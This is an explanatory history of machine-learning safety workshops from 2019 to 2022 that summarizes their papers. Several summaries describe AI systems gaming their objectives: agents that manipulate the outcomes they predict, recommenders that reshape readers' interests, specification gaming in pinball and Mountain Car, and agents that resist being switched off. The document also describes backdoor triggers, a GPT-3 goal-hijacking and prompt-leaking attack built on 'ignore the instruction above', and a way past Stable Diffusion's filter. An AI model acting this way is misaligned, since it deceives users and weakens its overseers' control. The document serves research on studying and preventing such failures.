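The Safe Machine Learning workshop took place in New Orleans on May 6, 2019. ICLR's *SafeML2019* (2019) lists four of its eight organizers as DeepMind employees. They took their three categories from a DeepMind blog post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, which Krakovna had announced on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. In outline, the definitions from ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* are:

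- *Specification* means stating what the system is for.
- *Robustness* means building it so that disturbances do not throw it off.
- *Assurance* means keeping watch over what it does, making sense of it and staying in control, both before people put it to use and while it runs.

Suppose a city uses a learning system to dispatch ambulances. If engineers reward it for a short average response time, it may neglect a few distant villages, which is a failure of specification. If the system works well until a flood closes half the roads, it lacks robustness. Assurance covers human dispatchers' ability to notice either problem, find its cause and take over.

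The organizers grouped near-term and long-term problems together under each heading. Specification included reward hacking, side effects and learning people's preferences, as well as fairness. These belong together because each involves a gap between the written objective and the intended one. For example, if past hiring decisions were prejudiced, a system that matches them perfectly meets its written objective but is prejudiced too. *Safe Machine Learning*, a tutorial at ICML that summer, used the same categories and gave historical bias in training data as an example of a specification problem.

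Robustness covered adaptation to new conditions, verification, worst-case performance and safe exploration. Assurance included interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs), monitoring, privacy and interruptibility, meaning that a system doesn't learn to avoid being switched off. Adaptation and monitoring had been in Steinhardt's first call in 2016, but the heading on side effects was new.

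This arrangement sorts problems by the kind of failure instead of by how far off the danger is, so a researcher can contribute without taking a position on superintelligent machines. But privacy fits awkwardly under monitoring and control, and some problems belong in two categories. When an agent finds an input that its reward model badly overrates, for example, the designers have both specified the wrong objective and built a reward model that is not robust. The categories still caught on, and CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, later used them to introduce AI safety to its readers.

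### What the organizers accepted

The organizers first asked for signed abstracts of up to four pages. They later switched to anonymous submissions of up to eight pages and moved the deadline from February 22 to March 1. In her report for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna counted 35 accepted papers and about 100 attendees.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
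| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Adversarial examples made up 40% of the program. Krakovna explained that half of the near-term submissions were on that subject, so the program largely reflected an existing imbalance in the field.

The imbalance looks larger when the papers are sorted by the workshop's own categories. Of the 30 near-term papers, 22 belong under robustness (counting safe reinforcement learning), six under assurance, and two, both on fairness, under specification. Reward hacking was the first topic in the call, but only papers in the long-term group were about problems of that kind.

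In one of the five long-term papers, Zac Kenton and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds and tested them in new ones. The agents avoided more catastrophes when the researchers combined several models or added a classifier that blocked dangerous actions. In another, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market for regulation, in which AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that a government supervises. The other three papers each describe a way a learning system can go wrong and test or prove a remedy.

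### Hidden incentives to change the task

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Shane Legg and Jan Leike studied systems that score better by changing the events they are supposed to predict. Krakovna's example is a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot can learn the owner's habits, or it can wake the owner early every morning, which makes the answer easy to guess. Both strategies raise its accuracy, but the designers only wanted the robot to learn the habits.

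*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) revised the work and renamed its main concepts. An auto-induced distributional shift is a distribution shift that a system causes by its own behavior. An incentive to cause one is hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. For example, a news recommender trained only on the next click cannot learn that today's article makes the reader more predictable tomorrow. The danger is that engineers could change the training method for an unrelated reason and unknowingly expose the incentive.

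To see whether this can happen, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it 0.5 more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to value only the current round, so it should defect. They counted cooperation as failure because it stands for any sacrifice that makes later rounds easier, such as waking the owner early.

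With ordinary training, the agents almost always passed. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, led many of the agents to cooperate. As the table shows, a steady cooperator is earning 0 and a steady defector −0.5 when the method compares scores, so it copies the cooperator. The selection favors learners whose earlier behavior improved their present situation, even though no single learner plans ahead. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more common.

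Cooperation can also arise without selection between learners. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, in which a single agent estimates the value of each action from experience, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Such an agent tends to repeat its last move, so it mostly receives the rewards for cooperating twice in a row (0) and defecting twice in a row (−0.5). It therefore estimates that cooperation is about as good as defection.

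The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner there, so selection no longer favors the one that made the sacrifice. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though it remained as high as 20% in some small populations.

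It failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing someone an article increases their interest in similar ones, and readers who dislike what they see come back less often. Recommenders with population-based training learned to predict clicks faster and more accurately, but they also changed readers' interests more and drove some kinds of reader away sooner. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the results don't show how strongly real recommenders change people. They do show that the training method changed the strategy the systems learned, even though the objective stayed the same.

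### Imitating the better demonstrations

Ryan Carey tested quantilization as a remedy for reward hacking, which he called specification gaming. Jessica Taylor, an organizer of the first reliability workshop, had proposed quantilization as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. The system ranks human demonstrations by the written reward they earn and imitates only the top fraction, *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth. If *q* is 1, it imitates all the demonstrations, and as *q* approaches zero, it picks only the highest-scoring one.

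A quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as the demonstrators did. Suppose one demonstrator in 1,000 cheats and cheating earns the highest score. A system that maximizes the score will always cheat, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will cheat at most 1% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this is a good bargain. He treated true performance as the written reward plus an unknown part that the designers left out. In the simplest case the unknown part is never positive, meaning that the written reward may flatter the system but never sells it short. If this part costs the demonstrators at most *k* on average, then

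true performance of the quantilizer ≥ its average written reward − *k*/*q*

For example, demonstrators may average 5 on the written reward, with an average of 8 for the best tenth. If *k* is 0.2, the quantilizer is guaranteed at least 8 − 2 = 6, and an imitator 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. If *k* is 0.5, the quantilizer's guarantee falls to 3 and the imitator's only to 4.5. Quantilization therefore gives a better guarantee than imitation only if the demonstrators seldom do harm that the written reward doesn't measure. Carey also proved that plain imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee if the written reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction.

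He then built three tasks in which the written reward differs from the real goal, and trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on each.

| Task | Written reward | Real goal | What the ordinary agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell |
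| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers beat the ordinary agents on the real goal in all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Krakovna wrote in her report that they beat both alternatives in every task, and Carey made a similar claim in his abstract, but his results section does not support it.

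Video Pinball was the one task that met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory predicted the best result there. Carey pointed out that his quantilizers learned from only a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly. Scarce data may have added to the problem, since the top 1% of his 380 pinball games is only about four games.

### Asking for help near a trap

Vanessa Kosoy's paper is about irreversible mistakes. In her example, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it chooses action A, but if it ever chooses B, it earns 0 forever. In another possible world, A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by trying an action, and whichever action it tries first will leave it earning 0 forever in one of the two worlds.

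Researchers measure such losses as regret, the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward the best possible strategy would have received. If an agent learns successfully, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Kosoy (2019) pointed out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most proofs that an agent will learn in this sense assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after falling into one. Neither assumption suits surgery or controlling a spaceship.

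Her solution is to let the agent hand over a decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and about how the advisor behaves in it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it currently is, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
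2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis still on the list.
3. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, the advisor decides.
4. The agent updates its hypotheses in light of what happened, drops any that have become very improbable, and eventually picks again.

In the example, the agent cannot at first rule out that A is the trap, so it delegates to the advisor, who chooses A. An advisor who avoids traps would not choose A if it were fatal, so this single delegation shows the agent that A is safe.

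Kosoy proved that total regret grows at most in proportion to the 3/4 power of the planning horizon (roughly, the number of rounds that matter to the agent), and the typical number of requests for help at most in proportion to the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on total regret rises eightfold and the limit on requests doubles. The limit on regret per round therefore halves, and the limit on requests per round falls to an eighth.

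The proof requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. A person who meets the first condition would be hard to find. If the advisor enters a trap even once, the agent drops the true hypothesis and from then on treats that trap as safe. Kosoy ran no experiments, and her result covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The limits it proves also become looser as the list of hypotheses gets longer, nearly tripling each time the list doubles.

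### Did the two communities meet?

Judging by the 35 papers, the organizers had limited success in bringing near-term and long-term researchers together. Near-term papers outnumbered long-term ones six to one, so long-term work made up 14% of the papers in New Orleans. As a rough comparison, Krakovna picked three of the 29 papers from the 2016 Barcelona workshop, or 10%, which is lower by about one paper.

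The organizers gave long-term work more room in the talks. The ICLR program lists three invited and three contributed talks, and two of the six were on long-term topics, Hadfield-Menell's on value alignment and Krueger's on hidden incentives. The reviewers also came from both groups. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, served alongside Solon Barocas, who studies fairness, and Carlini, who breaks defenses against adversarial examples. Near-term researchers who came for the talks heard about alignment, but few people in either group had submitted work that combined the two.

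Krueger's paper did combine them. He and his co-authors worried about systems that manipulate people to score well, and they tested the idea on a news feed, a present-day product. Avraham Ruderman's talk is another example. He and his colleagues searched for situations in which game-playing agents perform worst, and found simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal.

A panel with Hadfield-Menell, Cynthia Rudin, Catherine Olsson and Himabindu Lakkaraju discussed where the different kinds of safety research overlap. The main conclusion of the day's panels was that interpretability helps with all of them. Rudin had argued in her talk that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. The panels also discussed the connection Goodfellow had drawn in 2017 between adversarial examples and agents that exploit errors in a reward model.

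There was also a warning that although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, a solution to one may not be general enough for the other. For example, a defense that keeps a classifier accurate when someone changes an image by amounts too small to see won't help a reward model that gives the same score to a clean kitchen and one where the robot has pushed the dirt under the rug. Krueger's experiments support the warning. Context swapping worked in his small tests but failed in the news simulation, even though those two settings are far more alike than an image classifier and an advanced agent. If the warning is right, the 14 papers on adversarial examples may have added less to long-term safety than one might expect from their number.

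Goodfellow's own talk addressed part of this difficulty. He urged researchers to look beyond small changes to an image and to build dynamic defenses, which keep changing so that an attacker cannot reuse an input that worked once. Another panel, on research priorities, also asked for more realistic threat models and for richer environments to test alignment, such as one in the game Minecraft where an agent must build something new without touching what is already there.

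### Uncertainty, trust and constraints

Other workshops in 2019 besides Safe Machine Learning dealt with failures of this kind. *Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2019), which Steinhardt helped organize at the same conference, presented the search for systematic mistakes as a safety problem. In June, ICML hosted Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning in Long Beach. Its invited speakers included Tom Dietterich, an organizer of the first reliability workshop, and Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley student with a paper at Safe Machine Learning.

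ICML's *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019) opens with the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that is confident about pictures of cats. Such a classifier typically divides 100% of its confidence among ten digits, so it has to label every cat as a digit. Rejecting images for which its highest confidence is below, say, 80% doesn't help if it is 95% sure that a cat is a 3. The organizers therefore asked for better ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, better calibration, and robustness to both accidental and deliberate corruption. These topics had all been in the 2016 calls on reliability, and they now made up a whole workshop, without the questions about human values that had come to accompany them.

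*Towards Trustworthy ML* took place online on April 26, 2020, as part of an ICLR that had been due to meet in Addis Ababa. Its organizers, Papernot and other security researchers, complained that much research in their own field dealt with problems that were mathematically convenient but far from real threats. Their main example was the *Lp* ball, the set of all images that differ from an original by less than a fixed amount. They called robustness within this set a "toy" problem, still mostly unsolved, and noted that solving it would not make a real system safe.

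Among other things, they asked for defenses that use knowledge of how a system operates. For instance, a classifier that remembers earlier queries could notice someone submitting a thousand slightly different versions of one image. They also suggested treating a model's owner as the adversary. Most work on fairness assumes that the owner will cooperate, but a company that profits from a biased system may not want to fix it. The people affected by the system would then need tools that work without the company's cooperation.

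The organizers said they would welcome unfinished ideas even if they performed worse than known methods. Still, about ten of the 16 accepted papers were about attacking models or defending them. As at Safe Machine Learning, researchers mostly submitted what they were already working on. The list of topics included security, privacy, fairness and ethics, but not systems that pursue the wrong goals.

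"Safety" returned to a workshop title in 2021. In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, Chen, Xie and colleagues described the ICLR workshop of May 7 as a first attempt to bridge two communities. They wrote that security researchers study worst-case attacks, while safety researchers study constraints that a system must satisfy, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians. However, Safe Machine Learning had made a similar attempt two years earlier, when its organizers invited security researchers.

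The definition of safety was also narrower. A system can obey a constraint only after someone has written it down, and much of the alignment research at the earlier workshops began from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Judging by their titles, most of the 50 papers in the program are about attacks and defenses, and a few are about safe reinforcement learning. The closest to alignment is *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Hendrycks and four colleagues.

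The Cooperative AI workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 were about how AI systems can work together with people and with one another. This is a separate problem from aligning a single system. For example, two self-driving cars that meet on a one-lane bridge may block each other even if each does exactly what its owner wants.

### Where alignment papers went

Alignment was the main subject of the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop in December 2017, but not of any of these workshops from 2018 to 2021. Safe Machine Learning came closest, but alignment was only part of one of its three categories.

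Researchers could also present alignment work outside the three conferences. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reported 22 papers at a meeting held with the AAAI conference in Honolulu in January 2019. In August, the AISafety workshop met at IJCAI in Macao. The computer science bibliography dblp (2019) lists a paper from that workshop on value alignment by Andrea Loreggia and colleagues, and another on penalizing side effects by Krakovna and three co-authors. Krakovna had helped run the workshop in New Orleans three months earlier.

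## 2022: the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS

On December 9, 2022, NeurIPS hosted the *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, which was much larger than any earlier safety workshop. It lists 133 accepted papers, almost four times as many as Safe Machine Learning had in 2019. The organizers were Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Steinhardt had helped run all four of the 2016 and 2017 workshops on reliability and alignment, Krakovna had helped run Safe Machine Learning, and Song and Carlini came from the security workshops. Hendrycks had presented papers at several of these meetings.

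### Four problems from a 2021 paper

The workshop's four headings came from a research agenda that three of its organizers had written the year before with John Schulman of OpenAI. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. A long-tail risk comes from events that are individually rare but too varied to list. The workshop described its headings as follows:

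- *Robustness* means building systems that stay reliable when they meet adversaries or highly unusual situations.
- *Monitoring* means detecting anomalies, malicious use and functions of a model that nobody intended.
- *Alignment* means building models that represent human values and safely optimize them, although the values are hard to specify.
- *Systemic safety* means using machine learning against wider risks in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by public servants.

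Robustness had also been a heading at Safe Machine Learning in 2019, and monitoring and alignment cover much of what was then listed under assurance and specification. Systemic safety, which Hendrycks and colleagues had called "external safety" in their paper, was new. A model that finds security holes in a power company's software counts as systemic safety because it makes a successful attack less likely without improving any other AI system's behavior.

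Under robustness, the paper's examples of rare events include stop signs that a driver should ignore because they are on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted research on adversaries to look beyond changes to an image that are too small to see. For example, someone writing a malicious program only needs it to get past the detector, whether or not it is nearly identical to a harmless one.

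Monitoring can also produce too many warnings. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a system is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the innocent requests. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 9,999, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Operators who get so many false alarms soon stop checking them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore asked for detectors with few false alarms, and for ways to sort trivial anomalies from dangerous ones. They also classed backdoors as a monitoring problem. In their example, a face recognition system at a building's entrance works normally until someone wears a particular piece of jewelry, and then lets that person in.

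They argued that none of this could wait. A report for the US Department of Defense had found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The Internet began as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fixed this. They also thought competition would push companies to cut corners, as it had pushed Boeing with the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, killing 346 people. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an AI company can discard a model and train another within months, but it works better for training methods, which stay in use longer than any single model.

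### The day's program

NeurIPS 2022 met in New Orleans for one week and online the next, according to Synced's *NeurIPS 2022 Announces Its Outstanding Main Track Papers, Outstanding Dataset Benchmark Papers* (2022). The workshop ran from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time on the last day of the online week. These hours were convenient for Europe, but the second poster session began at 1:15 a.m. in Beijing.

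Six invited speakers had half an hour each. Sharon Li spoke on distribution shift and Bo Li on making models more trustworthy by adding reasoning. Dorsa Sadigh and David Krueger covered alignment, and David Bau described how to edit the knowledge stored in a model. Sam Bowman's talk was called "What's the deal with AI safety?" A panel of almost an hour followed.

All the accepted papers were posters, shown in two 45-minute sessions, which left about 40 seconds per poster for anyone who wanted to see them all. People who had traveled to New Orleans could talk longer at a social event on ML safety, which Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* lists for November 30 under the names of Krueger and Orpheus Lummis.

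### Prizes for papers and for risk analyses

The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Prizes for such explanations were a new idea for a workshop of this kind. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organizers' announcement on the forum LessWrong, the explanation had to be adequate and engage with existing arguments for existential risk or existing strategies to reduce it. The ML Safety Newsletter described the prize a little more broadly, to include catastrophic risks, and gave September 30 as the deadline for papers.

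In June of that year Hendrycks had co-written a guide to this sort of analysis, *X-risk analysis for AI research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), in which he and Mazeika complained that the field's talk of risk was seldom grounded in any method. The guide has three parts. The first is hazard analysis, as engineers in other industries practice it. A researcher who has built a scanner for backdoors, for example, would say which failure the scanner prevents and what else would have to go wrong for that failure to cause a disaster. The second part concerns the long term. The scanner works on today's models, so the researcher needs a reason to think that it, or something that grows out of it, will matter for much stronger ones.

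The last part concerns the balance between safety and general capabilities. A scanner makes a model safer without making it more capable. A better training method that also reduces errors does both, and if it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems as much as it improves their behavior, the balance is unchanged. This test is demanding and debatable, because much useful safety work also makes products better. Christiano's method for learning from human comparisons, for instance, would have done poorly on it.

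A weakness of paying for such analyses is that an author with a paper on image classifiers and no opinion about human extinction has a reason to write one anyway. A judge can tell whether the argument is competent, but hardly whether it influenced the research. Keeping the two prize pools separate helped somewhat, since authors could compete for the best-paper awards without making such an argument. The exercise may also have some value even for authors who do it for the money, because they have to read the arguments first.

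The organizers gave ten best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay by AE Studio, a software company that won one of them. Each award was worth $5,000 if they divided the money equally. AE Studio won in the adversarial robustness category for a paper on attacking language models. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* reports another award, for work on side effects. AE Studio also mentions winners from MIT, DeepMind and Berkeley, and names Stuart Russell. Russell co-wrote only one paper in the workshop program, a study of the Go-playing system KataGo, so that paper very probably won too.

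The conference page does not list the winners or the number of submissions or attendees. The acceptance rate is therefore unknown, and the 133 papers may reflect lenient selection as much as increased interest.

### Was it the first workshop to discuss existential risk?

The organizers wrote in their announcement that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to "emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". The most likely counterexample is Aligned Artificial Intelligence at NIPS 2017, which Krakovna described at the time as a more long-term version of the reliability workshops, but existential risk was not among the three challenges in its call.

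The claim therefore holds for what organizers put in their calls, but is weaker for what people talked about. A center for the study of existential risk co-sponsored the 2016 workshop in Barcelona, and the posters there included work on agents that resist being switched off, a problem that people study largely because of such risks. For six years organizers had presented this kind of research using examples such as self-driving cars and cleaning robots, so that nobody had to take a position on superintelligent machines before submitting a paper. In 2022 they asked authors to state such a position and offered to pay them for doing so.

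They did so mainly in front of readers who already cared. The workshop's abstract on the NeurIPS page mentions long-term and long-tail safety risks but not extinction or existential risk. Among the papers, only the abstract of *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* does. In that paper, Paul de Font-Reaulx argued that alignment researchers wrongly assume that the kind of AI that could pose an existential risk would have fixed aims. If its aims develop over its lifetime, as a person's do, then designers have to guide that development instead of choosing the right aims at the start. Authors who wanted the risk prize could have put their analysis in the body of the paper or in an appendix, so the abstracts may understate how many tried. Still, someone browsing the program would have seen a large workshop on robustness with a good deal of alignment work in it.

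### What the papers were about

The table sorts the 133 posters under the workshop's own headings. Each poster counts once, under the heading that best fits its title and abstract. One poster had no abstract, so it was sorted by title alone.

| Heading | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 60 | 45% |
| Monitoring | 32 | 24% |
| Alignment | 29 | 22% |
| Systemic safety | 5 | 4% |
| None of these | 7 | 5% |

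Many of the classifications are debatable. AE Studio's paper counts as robustness here, the category in which the company won its award, but the paper's abstract describes the attack as a way to misalign a model. Most of the seven papers that fit no category are about privacy.

At Safe Machine Learning in 2019, robustness made up 63% of the papers and long-term safety and value alignment 14%. Robustness's share had clearly fallen by 2022, but the increase in alignment's share is less certain. The 2019 robustness figure includes safe reinforcement learning, whereas the table counts four papers on safe exploration and constraints as alignment. Moving those four to robustness lowers alignment's 2022 share to 19%, which the 2019 workshop would have matched with two more alignment papers. Still, the number of alignment papers rose from five to at least 25.

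Adversarial examples are easier to compare because the term means the same thing in both years. They were the subject of 40% of the papers in 2019 and about 27% in 2022. Another nine papers in 2022 dealt with poisoned training data or backdoors.

The organizers' new heading, systemic safety, attracted only five papers. One reviewed how researchers evaluate malware detectors, one proposed audits that trace faults in jointly trained models to the responsible party, and one built a game in which agents betray each other. The other two applied methods from safety engineering, such as those used for aircraft, to the social harms of machine learning. For one of these, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners and found that the methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but were hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Both papers are about managing the risks of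 machine learning, which is not quite what the organizers had asked for. Few researchers at NeurIPS were working on cyberdefense or government decisions, and a call for papers with two months' notice was unlikely to change that.

Some of the work was not new. For example, Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues showed a study at this workshop that they had presented in the main track ten days earlier. It examined models that behave alike in training and in use.

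Robustness papers could also have gone to another NeurIPS 2022 workshop, Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning, whose *Call for Papers* invited work on any aspect of that subject. Its organizers recommended at most six pages, extended their deadline to October 5, five days after the one for ML Safety, and promised double-blind review with decisions by October 23. The scope was broad enough for most of the 60 robustness papers. A proof about reward functions would have fit less well, and the prize money at the ML Safety workshop gave anyone who wanted to argue about extinction a reason to submit there instead.

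### Attacks that need no hidden noise

Fabio Perez and Ian Ribeiro of AE Studio attacked GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they considered the most widely used in products. An application built on such a model typically sends it a fixed instruction, such as "correct the grammar of this text", followed by whatever the user has typed. The model receives both as one piece of text. If the user tells it to ignore the instruction above and print an insult, it may do so. Perez and Ribeiro called this goal hijacking. In a related attack, prompt leaking, the user gets the model to reveal the instruction, which the application's developer may have wanted to keep secret.

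Both attacks worked with simple handwritten sentences. In most research on adversarial examples since 2016, an attacker instead computes an imperceptible change to an image. Anyone who can type could attempt attacks like these two, and a defender cannot stop them by forbidding unusual inputs, because an order to ignore something is an ordinary sentence.

Javier Rando and colleagues found a similar gap in the filter that came with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. The filter was poorly documented, so they reverse-engineered it. It was meant to block sexual images but did not check for violence or gore, and it was easy to get disturbing content past it. They concluded that developers should document their safety measures fully so that outsiders can help improve them.

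Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked KataGo, a Go program as good as the best professionals. They trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched deeply enough to be close to superhuman. It won by tricking KataGo into ending the game early, at a point where the score happened to favor the attacker. It had not learned to play Go well, and human amateurs beat it easily.

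This flaw concerns when to stop playing, so it reveals little about KataGo's judgment in an ordinary game. The result matters more as evidence against the common hope that robustness will improve by itself as models become more capable, because KataGo outplayed nearly everyone and still lost to an opponent that beginners could have beaten. The attackers did have an advantage, since KataGo could not learn from its defeats.

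### Side effects and the final state

Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won the Oxford award for a way to penalize side effects. Their method measures how far the world is from some reference state and adds a penalty that they proved depends only on the agent's final impact. One way to get this property is to raise the penalty by the amount of any increase in distance and lower it by the amount of any decrease. If a robot's actions move the world from a distance of 0 to 3, then up to 5 and down to 1, the penalty rises by 3, rises by 2 and falls by 4, for a total of 1.

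Under this penalty, the robot can make a temporary mess, such as emptying a cupboard to reach the pipe behind it, as long as it puts everything back. In small grid worlds, agents with the penalty avoided side effects and still completed their tasks. But the penalty does not cover temporary harm, so a robot that shut the cat in the cupboard for an hour and then let it out would not be penalized. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that an agent with a reason to preserve the initial state may resist changes that people make, and the penalty does not obviously avoid this problem.

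### Goals that no reward can express

Skalse and Abate wrote two more papers for the workshop, both about the foundations of reward. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* disputes a basic idea in reinforcement learning, that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single number the agent receives at each step. Skalse and Abate proved that three natural kinds of task cannot be expressed this way, at least if the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present situation.

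Tasks with several objectives are one kind. Suppose a water truck can visit one of two villages each day, and the planners want the worse-served village to get as much water as possible. The best plan is to visit each on half of the days. Now let the truck earn a reward of *a* for a visit to the northern village and *b* for a visit to the southern one. If it goes north on a fraction *p* of days, then

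average reward = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The truck earns most by always going north if *a* is larger than *b*, and by always going south if *b* is larger. If they are equal, every plan earns the same, including one that never visits the south. No choice of *a* and *b* therefore makes the even split the single best plan. Rewards do work for some combinations of objectives. For example, planners who care about total deliveries, with the north counting double, can set *a* to 2 and *b* to 1. Skalse and Abate worked out the exact conditions under which multiple objectives can be reduced to a single reward in this way.

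Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A cautious investor may value her total gain at its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 to her and $200 about 14. The second $100 adds only about 4. But a reward that depends only on the current trade, and not on what she has already earned, has to be the same for each $100 gain.

The remaining kind, which Skalse and Abate called modal, was new to the literature. A modal task depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. For example, a robot might be instructed to always be able to return to where it started. A designer who knows the building can penalize the robot for going through any door that locks behind it. The same reward function would be wrong in a building where different doors lock, even though the instruction is the same.

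A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the agent should have a memory. If the truck's situation includes which village it visited yesterday, a reward of 1 for switching produces the even split. Silviu Pitis, Duncan Bailey and Jimmy Ba reached a compatible conclusion in another paper at the workshop. They started from axioms for how a rational agent with several objectives should choose, and derived that its rewards cannot be Markovian. For the truck and the investor, then, designers only have to keep track of more of the past, although this makes the learning problem larger. Memory does not solve the modal case, because a record of what happened contains no information about what else was possible.

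In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts that nobody can write out in full, and explained the gaps mostly by lack of foresight and the cost of engineering. The result in this paper also shows a different cause. No ordinary reward function can express the paper's tasks, so even a designer with perfect foresight and an unlimited budget could not write one.

### Learning wishes from imperfect choices

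Skalse and Abate's other paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is about inferring the reward from people's behavior instead. This requires a model of how people's wishes lead to their behavior. For example, an assistant that sees someone choose tea on 73 mornings out of 100 and coffee on 27 needs such a model to infer what the person wants. All the standard models are too simple.

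The *optimality* model assumes that people always take the best option. It implies that the two drinks are equally good, because this person takes both, and that the assistant may as well always make coffee. *Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes but assumes that worse ones are rarer. The probability of an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power *βR*, where *R* is its reward and *β* measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With *β* set to 1, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1 in favor of tea. The third common model, *causal entropy maximization*, gives the same answer as Boltzmann rationality for a single choice but different answers for sequences of choices, because it treats people as if they also valued variety in their own future behavior.

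A small error in such a model does not always matter. If the tea drinker is twice as consistent as the assistant assumes, the true difference is 0.5 instead of 1. All the estimated differences are off by the same factor, so tea still scores higher and the assistant does the right thing.

Impatience is more dangerous. Someone may value a slice of cake at 4 and the benefits of a run at 10, but those benefits are a month away, and the person gives anything that distant only 30% of its weight. The run then counts for only 3, so the person chooses the cake. An assistant that assumes people are patient will infer that this person values cake more than running, and will help them get cake. More observations of the same kind will make it more confident in this mistake.

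Skalse and Abate analyzed how far real behavior can depart from each of the three models before the inferred reward becomes misleading, and provided tools for analyzing new models in the same way. This was useful because much of the alignment research since 2016 had relied on inverse reinforcement learning, as Krakovna had noticed at the time. Their analysis is purely mathematical, so designers can use it to determine which departures are tolerable but need studies of people to learn which ones occur.

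Lev McKinney, Yawen Duan, Krueger and Gleave tested learned rewards by using the finished rewards to train new agents from scratch. The new agents sometimes failed to learn the intended behavior. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it, but that agent may do well because people keep correcting the reward in the places it visits. A new agent explores elsewhere, where the errors remain. Goodfellow had raised a similar worry in 2017 about agents that search out a reward model's worst mistakes.

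### Language models before ChatGPT

About 15 of the 133 papers studied language models, a subject the earlier workshops had hardly covered. Several of these papers tested whether a method for supervising or understanding language models worked at all.

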